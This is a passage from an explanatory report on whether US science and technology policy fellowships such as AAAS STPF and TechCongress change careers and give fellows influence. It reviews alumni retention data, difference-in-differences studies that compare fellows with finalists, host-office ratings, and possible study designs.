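A single list also misses moves between the fellowship and the date of the count. Brian Holloway, a fellow in 1997–98, was at Lockheed Martin in 2015 but had gone back to academia in between. A list can also go out of date within a year. In a March 2017 Knauss fact sheet, Jessica Foley, a 2015 fellow, credited the fellowship with leading to her "current position" at NOAA. When Sea Grant reused the quotation in a February 2018 fact sheet, it changed "current" to "previous".

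AAAS could have collected better information through its alumni surveys. It announced one in a 2019 newsletter and mentioned another recent one in a 2025 newsletter. But the headline percentages on its alumni website cover advocacy, professional contacts and skills (88% "gained lasting professional connections", for example), not the share of alumni who work in government.

Programs can trace their alumni through web searches as well as surveys. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* used web searches to identify the current roles of 2,035 of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's 2,284 former trainees (89%) and to reconstruct detailed career paths for 71%. If AAAS traced its alumni equally well and half of those it found were in government, the true share would be between about 45% and 55%, whatever the rest were doing.

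*Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* covers a smaller program, Canada's Health System Impact Fellowship for health researchers. Of the 87 alumni whose employment could be traced, 32 worked in academia and 25 in the public sector. The program isn't a close match for STPF, but its figures have a clear denominator, which AAAS's do not.

A useful dataset for STPF would include everyone who began a fellowship and record their previous job, host office and end date. It would also record their employer one, three, five and ten years after they finished, separate permanent jobs from new fellowships, and report how many people the researchers couldn't find. Publishing the results by branch and career stage would show whether retention changed because fellows made different choices or because the mix of people and placements changed.

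In 2021 testimony to the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, Moore proposed a public register of congressional fellows, listing their sponsors and the offices where they work. Moore also wanted Congress to recruit data scientists to analyze how many interns, fellows and staff stay. The register would not show what fellows did afterward, but researchers could use it to trace their careers without relying on each program's alumni list.

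Adding finalists who never became fellows would make the data even more useful. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, has tracked both fellows and finalists in other fellowship programs for at least eight years, so comparing them is feasible.

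## Whether fellowships change careers or select people already bound for government

Fellowships appear both to change careers and to select people already bound for government. In the best study of the question, former fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government in the year after the fellowship, but 57% of the finalists worked in government at some point. None of the four programs in that study is a science or technology program. The result makes it more plausible that STPF and TechCongress change careers, but it doesn't show how often they do.

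### The programs and their finalists

Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts of four American programs:

- The Presidential Management Fellows (PMF) program, which began in 1977, gave people with advanced degrees two-year jobs in federal agencies.
- Govern For America places people at the start of their careers in state governments for two years.
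- Foster America places professionals from other fields in child welfare agencies.
- Public Rights Project places lawyers in state and local government offices to work on civil rights.

According to the same team's policy brief, *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), the programs supplied lists of fellows and finalists, and Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, supplied their job and education histories. The histories run from ten years before each person applied to up to nine years after.

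The dataset has 31,153 person-years, or about 14.6 years per person. If everyone's history includes the full ten years before applying, the average person has less than five years of data afterward. The results for later years must therefore come mostly from the older cohorts.

Some programs reject finalists at the last stage, while others, including PMF, accept people they then can't place. PMF applicants went through a résumé and transcript review, two assessments and a structured interview, according to *Elevate and Strengthen the Presidential Management Fellows Program* (Corrin, Morrissey and Fabian, 2024). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, then named the finalists, who had 12 months to find an agency that would hire them. Over a ten-year period, only about half of finalists succeeded. The White House ordered the program's closure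 in February 2025, according to the Presidential Management Fellows Program's *PMF as a Pathway*.

### How difference-in-differences works

If fellows and finalists already differed before the fellowship, comparing them only afterward would be misleading. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed:

Effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

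Suppose these are the shares of each group working in government:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10% | 75% | +65 points |
| Finalists | 12% | 47% | +35 points |
| Estimated effect | | | 30 points |

The calculation assumes that without the fellowship, the fellows' share would also have risen by 35 points, from 10% to 45%. The share reached 75%, so the calculation attributes the other 30 points to the fellowship. Comparing only the "after" column would give 28 points, because that comparison ignores the finalists' small head start.

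The assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount is called *parallel trends*. Fellows can start out more or less likely than finalists to work in government, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without the fellowship (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*).

The method also assumes that the fellowship has no effect before it begins. That assumption would be wrong if people stopped looking for other government jobs after learning in spring that they had a fellowship. Their "before" figure would then be too low, and the rise would look too large.

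The 17 cohorts didn't all start in the same year, so Sciepura and colleagues used a *staggered* version of the method. A typical version works like this:

1. Take one cohort and use the last year before its fellowship as the baseline.
2. Calculate how much the fellows' share in government changed between the baseline and a later year.
3. Calculate the same change for people who had not had a fellowship by that later year.
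4. Subtract the second change from the first.
5. Repeat for every cohort, and average the results separately for one year after the start, two years after, and so on.

An older approach puts all the cohorts into a single regression, which adjusts for each person's usual outcome and for each calendar year. But this regression also compares new fellows with earlier fellows, which can distort the estimate. Suppose the true effect is 30 points at first and fades to 20 after five years. If the 2010 fellows are the comparison group for the 2015 fellows, their 10-point decline makes the 2015 effect look like 40 points. In extreme cases, the regression can give a negative estimate even when the fellowship helped everyone.

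The choice between the two approaches probably matters less than this example suggests. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers and found that the older and newer methods usually agreed. The estimate changed sign in 12% to 15% of comparisons, and some of those changes were statistical noise. The bigger risk for the fellowship study is that fellows and finalists would have had different careers even without the fellowship.

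### What fellows and finalists did next

The 30-point gap in the year after the fellowship shrank over time, but it was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, or six years after the end of a two-year program.

Linos and colleagues found no evidence that the gap arose because fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind, or because finalists were more likely to be in graduate school. The finalists had found work elsewhere. They were more likely than fellows to work in education or academia (by 12 points), professional services such as consulting or law (7 points), and other private companies such as software firms and banks (6 points).

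The academic category includes state universities, whose staff are public employees. This choice would matter more in a study of STPF, because many of its applicants could otherwise work at universities. Counting state universities as government would raise the share of finalists in government and make the fellowship look less effective.

Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the results suggest the barrier to government work is access rather than motivation. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, while a fellowship offers one application, a clear timetable and a group of peers. On this reading, fellows already wanted to work in government, as the selection objection holds, but without the fellowship many would have given up or taken another offer first. This interpretation is reasonable, but the study can't distinguish it from others,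 such as fellows coming to like government work once they were there.

### Whether finalists are a fair comparison

Finalists are a much better comparison group than the general population or people who never applied. But programs don't choose among finalists at random. A selection committee might prefer people who seem determined to stay in government, and those people would have been more likely to stay even without the program.

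PMF's two-step process raises a similar problem. A finalist who badly wanted a federal career could apply to dozens of agencies, while one with an attractive consulting offer might apply to none. The first is more likely both to become a fellow and to be in government five years later. Corrin and colleagues report that halfway through the 2024 search period, agencies had hired only 85 of the 825 finalists. Anyone who couldn't or didn't want to wait had good reason to look elsewhere.

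On the other hand, many PMF finalists didn't get PMF jobs because agencies hired fewer people than they had predicted. OPM aimed to name about 80 finalists for every 100 that agencies said they would need, and half still weren't hired. These hiring shortfalls have little to do with finalists' motivation, so the finalists who weren't hired are a fairly good comparison group.

Difference-in-differences removes some, but not all, of the bias from selection. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out the conditions that selection into a program must meet for parallel trends to hold. The traits that determine who gets in must not predict how much people's outcomes would have changed without the program. For example, if commitment to public service helps an applicant become a fellow, it must not also predict a larger rise in the chance of working in government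 even without the fellowship.

That is hard to believe about students. Suppose 200 graduate students, none of whom works in government, apply for a fellowship that has no effect on their careers. The 100 who are strongly committed to public service all become fellows, and 60 of them take government jobs after they graduate. The 100 who are less committed are all rejected as finalists, and 40 of them take government jobs. Difference-in-differences would still estimate an effect of 20 percentage points, because the share working in government rises from zero to 60% among fellows and from zero to 40% among finalists.

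Checking earlier years wouldn't reveal the problem, since both groups were at zero in all of those years. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences in trends even when the earlier data are more informative. The method works better for people with long careers behind them, whose past jobs help predict what they would do next.

Difference-in-differences can also give wrong answers. Ghanem and colleagues used it to reanalyze a job-training program whose true effect was known from an experiment. Their estimate was badly biased when they ignored participants' backgrounds and less biased when they accounted for them.

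Selection could explain the whole result only if fellows would have been 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to enter government without the fellowship. That seems too large a difference between people who all reached the last stage of the same competition. A difference of five or ten points is more plausible, so the fellowship's true effect could well be smaller than 30 points.

### A smaller study of summer fellows

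An older comparison at Harvard found a smaller effect. The Rappaport fellowship pays Boston-area graduate students a stipend to work for a summer, mostly in state or local government. *The Impact of the Rappaport Public Policy Fellows Program on Career Trajectories* (Glaeser, Luberoff and colleagues, 2011) found that 41 of 102 employed former fellows (40.2%) worked in the public sector, compared with 24 of 91 finalists (26.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference is about 1 to 27 points.

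Glaeser and colleagues, who worked for the two Harvard institutes connected with the program, including the one that ran it, argued that the choice between finalists was close to random. The committee tried to spread fellowships across schools and subjects, which could explain why Harvard students made up 69% of the unsuccessful finalists but only half of the fellows. A finalist rejected because too many came from Harvard is a good comparison for a fellow. But the comparison group also included people who had turned down a fellowship, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Connecting fellowship and public service*. Those people may have been less interested in government, which would exaggerate the fellowship's effect.

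The missing data are a bigger problem. The institute had records for all but two of its fellows, but it had to search the internet for the finalists and found nothing on 29 of 148. Glaeser and colleagues thought this would make the program look less effective than it was, because public employees are easier to find online, which would inflate the finalists' government share. They may be right, but the possible error is large. The finalists' share would be 20% if none of the 29 had government jobs and 44%, higher than the fellows', if all of them did.

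Professional profiles have similar gaps. People without a profile are missing, and some people in national security jobs may not list those jobs. Outdated profiles could also make the effect seem to last longer than it does, because someone who left government but never updated their profile still appears to work there. More fellows than finalists start out in government, so this error would tend to preserve the initial difference between the two groups.

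### Whether PMF, or jobs that simply continue, explain the result

PMF was probably much larger than the other three programs. It named 417 finalists in 2017, according to the Watson Institute's *Rachel Lowenstein Named Presidential Management Fellowship Finalist*, and 1,100 in 2022. A class of 417 would be about a fifth of the 2,141 people in the study, and a class of 1,100 would be about half. The policy brief doesn't give the number of people from each program. If most came from PMF, the 30 points mainly reflect one federal hiring program, and the other three could have had much larger or smaller effects.

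PMF also gave its fellows federal jobs that could become permanent. After the two-year program, a fellow might still be in the same job in the third year without having applied for another, while a finalist had to apply for a government job. Some of the 30 points could come from fellows staying in their jobs. This is still an effect of the program, but another fellowship wouldn't have it unless it also led directly to a job.

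Evidence from other programs fits this explanation. Teach For America places graduates in two-year, full-time teaching jobs in which school districts employ them directly. From 2007, it used interview scores to decide whom to admit. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) compared applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Neither interviewers nor applicants knew where the cutoff would be, so the two groups should have been almost identical. A year after their service ended, those who had taught were 43 percentage points more likely to work in education. Only 31% of applicants answered the survey, though Dobbie and Fryer found no sign that the response rate jumped at the cutoff.

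Teach For America also runs a tutoring fellowship for college students, which doesn't lead straight into a teaching job. Jung, Robinson and Loeb (2025), in *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline*, used the same kind of cutoff to study about 6,000 applicants. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to Teach For America's main program from 6.7% to nearly 19%.

The two programs that put people in regular jobs, PMF and Teach For America, had estimated effects of 30 and 43 points (the 30-point estimate also covers the three smaller programs). The two that didn't, the Rappaport and tutoring fellowships, had estimated effects of 14 and 12 points. These studies measured different outcomes for different people, so the pattern is only suggestive. But STPF and TechCongress fellows usually have to find a new job when their term ends, so it would be safer to expect an effect closer to 12 or 14 points.

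Jung and colleagues also found that tutoring had little effect on education majors, most of whom had already decided to teach, but produced a gain of 14 points among everyone else. If the same is true of policy fellowships, a program that selects the applicants most committed to a policy career will have a high retention rate and a small effect. A program that admits undecided applicants might have a lower retention rate but change more careers.

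### Why 57% can't be subtracted from a retention rate

The 57% of finalists who worked in government is a poor estimate of the share of fellows who would have done so without the fellowship. AAAS reports that about half of its fellows are in policy work when the fellowship ends. Subtracting 57% from 50% would suggest that the fellowship lowered the share working in government by seven points, but the first figure counts work in government and the second counts policy work at the end of the fellowship.

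The main error is that the 57% is a cumulative share, while most retention rates are snapshots. Liebman, Poftak and colleagues (2015) updated the Rappaport study and reported both:

| | Fellows | Finalists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now in the public sector | 34% | 22% | 12 points |
| Ever in the public sector | 54.5% | About 36% | About 18 points |

Each row gives a positive effect. But subtracting the share of finalists who had *ever* worked in the public sector (36%) from the share of fellows who work there *now* (34%) gives minus two percentage points.

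The comparison also requires the two groups to be similar. The 57% comes mostly from people who had applied for federal, state or local government jobs, and many of them had degrees that prepared them for such work. A biologist who narrowly misses an STPF fellowship has more reason to stay in research. The share of STPF finalists who enter government could easily be half as large, which would make a retention rate of 50% much more impressive.

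Subtracting the 30 points from STPF's 50% doesn't show that 20% of its fellows would have entered policy anyway. The subtraction would be valid only if the effect on scientists were the same as the effect on PMF finalists, and nobody has measured the effect on scientists. The outcomes also differ, since AAAS's figure includes policy jobs outside government.

### Whether a short posting can redirect a scientific career

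The closest evidence about scientists comes from a program that trained physicians to do research. From 1953, the Associate Training Program brought young doctors to the NIH campus to work with its scientists for two or three years. Participation counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War the program attracted many doctors who had little interest in research and mainly wanted to avoid the draft. By one estimate, close to 80% of eligible male medical graduates applied in 1971.

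This made the program unusually useful for studying selection, because an application was weak evidence of the career someone wanted. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who had interviewed for the program between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. After their training, 69% of the attendees took a research-focused job, compared with 46% of the others.

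Some of that 23-point gap came from selection. The attendees had published more before they applied, were more likely to have a PhD, and had more often gone to leading medical schools. Difference-in-differences couldn't correct for this, because medical students have no earlier careers to compare. Azoulay and colleagues instead estimated each applicant's chance of attending from his record, and gave more weight to applicants who attended despite a low chance or didn't attend despite a high one.

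Suppose that 100 applicants each had an 80% chance, and that 80 attended and 20 didn't. Each attendee gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the others gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The two groups now each count as 100 people. Doing this for every level of chance produces two groups with similar records. (Azoulay and colleagues also adjusted the weights for applicants who left research early.)

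After weighting, attendees were still 17 percentage points more likely to start in a research job, so differences in their records explained about a quarter of the original gap. The effect on the last job of their careers was similar. Attendees also published about 64% more papers.

The method can't adjust for something that interviewers noticed but nobody recorded. Azoulay and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The effect on publications was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who hadn't published anything when they applied, and whose research promise was therefore hard to judge. People who stayed for three years went on to do more research than those who stayed for two, though the NIH may have kept the most promising people. Former interviewers also recalled finding it very hard to choose. One successful applicant, the future Nobel laureate Harold Varmus, suspected that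 he got in partly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet.

This is good evidence that two or three years in a different setting can redirect the career of a highly trained person for decades, but it is weaker evidence about policy fellowships. The NIH associates were at the start of their careers, and for many the program was their first serious experience of research. STPF fellows have usually finished a doctorate, and often apply because they already want a change. The NIH also trained its associates for work that other employers wanted and could pay for, while a congressional office may have no money to keep a fellow it likes.

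### What a study of STPF or TechCongress would need

Such a study would need a list of everyone who reached the final stages, including rejected applicants. Azoulay and colleagues could do their study only because an archivist found boxes of the unsuccessful applicants' index cards in the National Archives in 2015. The list should include the reason each unsuccessful finalist didn't become a fellow. Researchers should group people who declined an offer separately, since they may have had other plans.

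AAAS could compare its fellows with people its committee interviewed but didn't rank highly enough, or with executive-branch finalists who went through placement week without a suitable offer. Like the PMF finalists, these finalists may have been choosier or less appealing to agencies. If comparisons with both groups gave similar results, it would be harder to attribute those results to selection.

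AAAS's scores make a third approach possible. Like Dobbie and Fryer, researchers could compare applicants whose first-round scores were just above and just below the cutoff for the next round. Most of those just above it would still not become fellows. Suppose that passing the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of a fellowship by 20 percentage points and the chance of later working in government by four. The effect of the fellowship would then be 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20 percentage points. But dividing by 0.2 makes the margin of error five times as large, so this approach would require many years of applications.

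A direct comparison with finalists would need fewer people. If half of fellows and 35% of finalists end up in government, a study needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. STPF had 284 fellows in 2021–22, according to ASU News' *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program* (2021), so one or two classes would be enough for an overall result. Separate results for professors, new PhDs and retired engineers would need more classes. A study of TechCongress would have to include nearly every fellow the program has ever had, and as many finalists, to detect a gap of about 16 points.

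The researchers would also need each applicant's job history. Many STPF applicants have worked for years, so their job histories should predict their later careers better than a student's could. For applicants who have just finished a PhD, the researchers would have to rely on weighting by field, experience and selection scores.

The researchers should trace fellows and finalists in the same way. If AAAS found its fellows through its alumni network and its finalists through web searches, the comparison would have the same problem as the Rappaport study. The researchers should also count people still in the host office separately from those who moved to another government job, to show how much of the effect comes from fellows staying where they were.

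A lottery would be the most convincing design. Glaeser and colleagues point out that if a program chose among its finalists at random, researchers could later compare those who were chosen with those who weren't. The program could still admit the clear favorites as usual and draw lots only among candidates the committee couldn't choose between. TechCongress would need many years to learn much from this, but AAAS might have enough close decisions to get an answer within a few classes of fellows.

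## How much influence fellows gain

Fellows take on real work within a couple of months, and the host offices that answer surveys rate them very highly. But nobody has measured how often a fellow changes what an office decides. Some former fellows later reach senior posts, but programs name them without reporting what share of alumni do.

Influence during the fellowship and seniority afterward need separate evidence, because a fellow can have one without the other. A fellow might reshape a bill and then return to a laboratory, or have little influence during a year at an agency but help run it 15 years later.

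### What fellows do in a congressional office

The most detailed account of fellows' work in Congress is still Shorr's 2018 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. Shorr interviewed ten TechCongress fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). The fellows described the tools they had used to act on an issue.

| Tool | Fellows who cited it, out of ten |
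|---|---|
| Letters from a member of Congress to an agency or company | 7 |
| Staffing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Letters are fairly easy to learn to write, and they can put pressure on an agency or company without a vote. One fellow said that letters shame the recipients into acting, while another thought that an office that really cared about an issue should legislate instead.

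Two in ten is probably too low an estimate of how many fellows work on a bill over a full year, because five of the ten were still serving and Shorr waited only until their third month to interview them. The counts also don't show how much time fellows spent on each tool. For example, only one fellow mentioned commissioning studies, but that fellow requested many of them from Congress's research services.

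Fellows took on responsibility quickly. In the first month, one noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. When another fellow's closest colleague left after two months, the office gave the fellow that job until it found a replacement. A third was soon taking meetings alone, although he thought that at first he had probably created more work than he saved.

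Some committee offices meet almost constantly with lobbyists and other outside interests, and supervisors particularly valued having a fellow in these meetings to check technical claims. If a fellow's doubts about a company's claim change what the office does next, that influence will not appear in any hearing transcript or bill.

This is better evidence of what fellows do than of how often they fail. Shorr did not set out to look for weaknesses, and put suggestions for improving the program in a separate, confidential report. The public version still contains some criticism. A few fellows had ended up in dysfunctional offices where colleagues competed for credit.

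### How host offices rate their fellows

AAAS has surveyed the USAID offices that hosted STPF fellows, and All Native Managed Services published the results. Offices rated how strongly they agreed that the fellow had had a meaningful impact on the office's work, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 4.93 from 14 responses in 2019–20 and 4.79 from 28 in 2020–21.

These averages mean that few, if any, of the offices that replied were dissatisfied. If every office gave a whole number, an average of 4.93 means that 13 of the 14 strongly agreed and one agreed. In the second year, at least 22 of the 28 must have given the top rating.

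But the survey was optional, and in 2018–19, when USAID had 27 fellows, only one office completed it. AAAS then rewrote its surveys and did more to encourage offices to reply. If each response covers one fellow, the response rate rose to 52% in 2019–20 (14 of 27) and 74% in 2020–21 (28 of 38).

Fellows rated their own impact at 4.52 in 2019–20 and 4.25 in 2020–21, lower than their hosts rated it. Missing responses could explain much of this gap. All 38 fellows answered in the second year, but apparently ten host offices didn't. If those ten had given an average rating of 3 ("neither agree nor disagree"), the average across all offices would have been 4.32, close to the fellows' 4.25. Modesty could also explain the gap, as could the pandemic, because fellows working from home may have seen less of what became of their work.

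In 2018–19, fellows' written comments described problems that did not appear in the host survey. One fellow's original project fell through, and the supervisor had trouble finding the fellow other work. Another believed the team had taken fellows as a stopgap because that was easier than hiring employees. A third thought their office did well with engineers and natural scientists but struggled with social scientists. Such complaints were probably not typical, because the 24 fellows who answered that year rated their impact 4.25 on average. But only one host office replied to the host survey, and it gave its fellow the highest possible mark.

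The most useful statement on the host survey was that the fellow had done worthwhile work that the office would otherwise have left undone, because rating it required offices to consider what would have happened without the fellow. Offices gave it average ratings of 4.93 and 4.82. This is reasonable evidence that fellows added to what their offices could do, but weaker evidence that they influenced decisions, because an understaffed office would say the same of any capable extra person.

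USAID's spending on fellows may be better evidence than its ratings. Outside sponsors usually pay for fellows in Congress, but USAID paid for its own, and it took 38 in 2020–21, up from 27 the year before. The agency presumably thought it was getting something for the money. But if the fellow who complained of being a stopgap was right, some offices were mainly paying for an easier way to fill a position.

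### Expertise and political skill

Technical expertise may account for less of a fellow's influence than the programs' recruitment suggests. One of the TechCongress fellows with the most policy experience told Shorr that being an engineer was not the reason for their success: "I'm an activist more than a technologist". The fellow argued that an engineer usually knows far more than a congressional office can use, and that this knowledge is worthless without a sense of what is politically practical. In the fellow's view, breaking a problem into small pieces that an office could act on mattered more than technical knowledge.

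One supervisor found that AAAS fellows had a harder time than TechCongress fellows in getting beyond their research specialty, and knew less about how government works. Another rated TechCongress fellows about equal to those from other programs, but better than some Robert Wood Johnson Foundation fellows, who tended to want to watch. These are two people's opinions from interviews about TechCongress, so they can't establish which program's fellows are more effective. Still, the difficulty the first supervisor described is believable for someone who has spent ten years on one research problem.

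The USAID ratings support the same conclusion. Host offices gave fellows' general scientific and technical skills, such as research methods and analysis, an average of 4.79 in both years, but rated the value of their specific disciplinary knowledge lower, at 4.29 and 4.46. Fellows may often be useful because they can read evidence critically and learn quickly, even outside their own field.

Expertise still matters. In a meeting about encryption, someone has to know whether the visitor's claim is true, and political instinct isn't enough to judge that. Another TechCongress fellow worried about overconfidence outside his own field. He had once disagreed with two other fellows on an issue he knew well, which made him more cautious about subjects he didn't know. An office that treats its fellow as an expert on all technology could be worse informed than one that knows the limits of its fellow's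 knowledge.

### Tracing a decision back to a fellow

William Moomaw, a chemist from Williams College, served as a AAAS fellow with Senator Dale Bumpers in 1975–76 and played a key role in Congress's response to ozone damage from fluorocarbons. Even he told Scribner and Shoaf that so many people shape a bill before it passes that it is "often impossible to recognize one's original contribution, let alone take credit for it". He added that fellows could easily start to believe their contributions were greater than they were.

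Fellows also work anonymously, so when they do the job well, the public record names someone else. Paul Horwitz, a physicist who served with Senator Edward Kennedy in the same year, did not want to be a legislative aide permanently, partly because the work required anonymity. Four decades later, a TechCongress fellow told Shorr that success in one office meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for".

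Preventing a bad decision may leave no public record. Arthur Silverstein, who held a fellowship in 1976–77, stressed that a fellow's most important contributions may include preventing a pointless hearing or keeping a member of Congress from taking an ill-considered position. One TechCongress fellow called other congressional offices that were pursuing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to stop or change course. Counting bills would rank this fellow below one who helped introduce a bad bill that went nowhere.

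It is also hard to check whether a fellow stopped a proposal, because the other office might have dropped it anyway. The fellow considered the proposals misguided, but their sponsors presumably disagreed, so even a clear case of influence wouldn't prove that policy had improved.

The achievements that programs list for their fellows imply very different amounts of influence. TechCongress credits its fellows with "helping organize" the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, a modest claim that the subcommittee's staff could confirm. It also credits them with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which restricts imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. This implies that the law would have failed, or at least passed later, without a fellow. TechCongress doesn't describe what the fellow did, so outsiders can't judge whether "driving"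 is accurate.

A California example is more convincing because it describes a specific change to a bill. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact* (2025), a former state legislator recalls employing eight fellows from the California Council on Science and Technology, which runs a similar program for the state government. Safety advocates had brought the legislator's committee a bill to ban certain chemicals from cosmetics. The committee's staff were experts in environmental law but not scientists. The fellows' research showed that the European Union already had standards that satisfied the advocates and manufacturers could meet. The committee then rewrote the bill to adopt those standards.

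The account describes a proposal from before the fellows' research, what they found, and a different proposal afterward. But the advocates or the manufacturers might have raised the European rules themselves. The legislator also strongly supports the program, and later helped persuade the state to give it $30 million. The account also says that manufacturers adopted the standards across the United States, but that depended on many decisions made after the fellows finished their work.

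In October 2003, the House also passed a resolution recognizing the "substantial contributions" of fellows as a group, according to APS News' *House Resolution Recognizes Congressional Fellowship Programs* (2004). Resolutions like this are evidence of goodwill more than of influence, and one of the co-sponsors, Representative Rush Holt, was a former fellow.

### Senior posts after the fellowship

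Holt, a physicist, was an American Physical Society fellow in 1982–83. By January 2004 he was in his third two-year term in the House, so voters must have first elected him in 1998, about 15 years after the fellowship. As a member of Congress, he could vote on laws that a fellow can only help draft.

Several STPF alumni have reached senior positions in the institutions where they served. Lyric Jorgenson, a fellow at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2008–09, became its associate director for science policy in her 15th year at the agency, leading a team of more than 60 people (AAAS, 2024). Tara Schwetz, an NIH fellow from 2012 to 2014, became one of the agency's deputy directors. Ana Unruh Cohen, a House fellow in 2001–02, was leading the Democratic staff of the House Natural Resources Committee in 2025 (AAAS, 2025).

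The fellowship's effect on these careers probably varies. Unruh Cohen said that it opened a career in policy that she "didn't know existed" when she finished her graduate degree, which is fairly strong testimony that it changed her direction. The connection is weaker for D. J. Patil, a mathematician and STPF alumnus. *One Year in Washington Opens up a Whole New World of Possibility* (Pearl, 2019) notes that Patil worked in academia and industry before becoming the first US chief data scientist in 2015. The fellowship may have helped Patil get that position, but so may the work in between.

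Programs choose such examples because they are impressive. *As the Congressional Science Fellowship Turns 50, Former Fellows Reflect* (Johnson, 2023) profiled three former American Physical Society fellows. Two held senior federal jobs, and the third ran a consulting business. Johnson was the society's senior public relations manager, and the article appeared just as applications for the next class opened. The three profiles therefore don't show what share of the society's fellows reach senior federal jobs.

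A list of successful alumni can't show what share of fellows succeed because it leaves out everyone else. AAAS counts 4,645 alumni. If 50 of them had reached posts as senior as Jorgenson's, the share would be about 1%, and if 500 had, it would be about 11%. AAAS could fill its newsletter with equally impressive profiles in either case.

Dividing by all 4,645 alumni would also be misleading, because recent fellows haven't had time to reach senior posts. Holt and Jorgenson both took about 15 years. Suppose 100 alumni have held senior posts, and all of them are among 2,000 who finished at least 15 years ago. The rate would be 5% among alumni who have had enough time, but only about 2% among all alumni.

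Even a correct figure for the share of fellows who reach senior posts would need to be compared with the share of finalists who do. If 5% of fellows and 4% of finalists from the same years reached senior posts, the fellowship would account for at most a small part of its alumni's success.

The percentages on the AAAS alumni website cover alumni more broadly. AAAS reports that 88% gained lasting professional connections, 84% "translate scientific content to address complex problems", and 76% continued to advocate for specific policies. AAAS gives no date or sample size for these figures. They may come from the survey it announced in 2019, but nothing on the website confirms this.

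Even with better documentation, the percentages would describe skills, contacts and effort, not results. A professor who explains flood risk to a town council is translating scientific content, whether or not the council listens. Someone who advocates for a policy for 20 years without success still counts toward the 76%. The 88% is perhaps the most relevant to influence, since knowing whom to call is a large part of getting advice heard, including for people outside government. But finalists who took other policy jobs would have made lasting connections too. AAAS would learn more by asking alumni whether an official had acted on their advice in the past year, and what the official did.

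Another fellowship program was able to survey applicants who hadn't taken part as a comparison group, but they had generally had less time to build careers than its alumni. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* describes a 2024 survey that reached 189 alumni of a postdoctoral program at the US National Cancer Institute and 52 highly qualified applicants who had interviewed but not taken part. About 92% of the applicants had finished their postdoctoral work since 2010, while some alumni had finished as early as 1987. Among those who gave their age, 40% of alumni were 50 or older, compared with 25% of applicants. The age difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few applicants a real difference could easily go undetected. If more alumni than applicants held senior jobs, some of the gap could reflect their extra years of work. A study of STPF could avoid this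 problem by comparing fellows with finalists who applied in the same year.

### How to measure influence

The best way to measure influence during the fellowship would be to compare offices that got a fellow with offices on the same committee that tried to recruit one and failed. Comparing all offices with and without fellows wouldn't work, because offices that want a technologist are already more interested in technology. The offices should share a committee because committee assignments determined seven of ten decisions to host a fellow in Shorr's sample.

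In executive agencies, AAAS already collects much of the information researchers would need. After interview week, finalists and offices rank each other. An office that lost its preferred finalist to another office and ended up with no fellow could serve as a comparison for the office that got that finalist. Finalists probably prefer better-run offices, so researchers should compare how much each office's work changed over the year, not just its output at the end.

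They should also decide in advance what to measure. In Congress, they could count letters, amendments and requests for studies, and ask experts to score the quality of hearing questions without knowing which offices had fellows. A TechCongress fellow who helped prepare for the 2018 hearings with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought that their own office had done far better than most, and blamed the weak questioning elsewhere on a lack of technical staff. Blind scoring could have tested whether that office's questions were better.

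Such a study would need about 64 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect. STPF had 38 congressional fellows in its 2025–26 class, so two classes would be enough if nearly every host office took part. TechCongress has about 15 fellows a year, so it would need more than four years.

The comparison would be harder to interpret if fellows influenced other offices. If a fellow persuades a neighboring office in the comparison group to drop a bad bill, the study could overestimate or underestimate the fellowship's effect. Researchers would need to ask fellows which other offices they had worked with, and leave those offices out or analyze them separately.

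Finding out which decisions fellows prevented requires evidence from inside the office. Fellows could keep a short monthly log of the advice they gave and what the office was planning at the time, and supervisors could separately record what the office did and why. For bills, researchers could compare drafts from before and after the fellow's comments, as the California legislator did from memory. Congressional offices may be reluctant to share drafts of bills they abandoned, even in confidence. But a dated log would at least spare fellows and supervisors from working out years later whose idea each law was, when they already know which ones succeeded.

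## What becomes of fellows who return to their fields

About a quarter of each STPF class returns to its old field. This serves the "humble" purpose of the early fellowships if those fellows share what they learned, but it is a loss if the year away damages a scientist's research career and the scientist never uses the experience again. Former fellows describe many benefits, and a study of a related program found that academics who returned from a government agency helped junior colleagues win grants. No published study appears to compare the policy work of returned fellows with that of similar scientists who never held a fellowship.

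### Three early physicists

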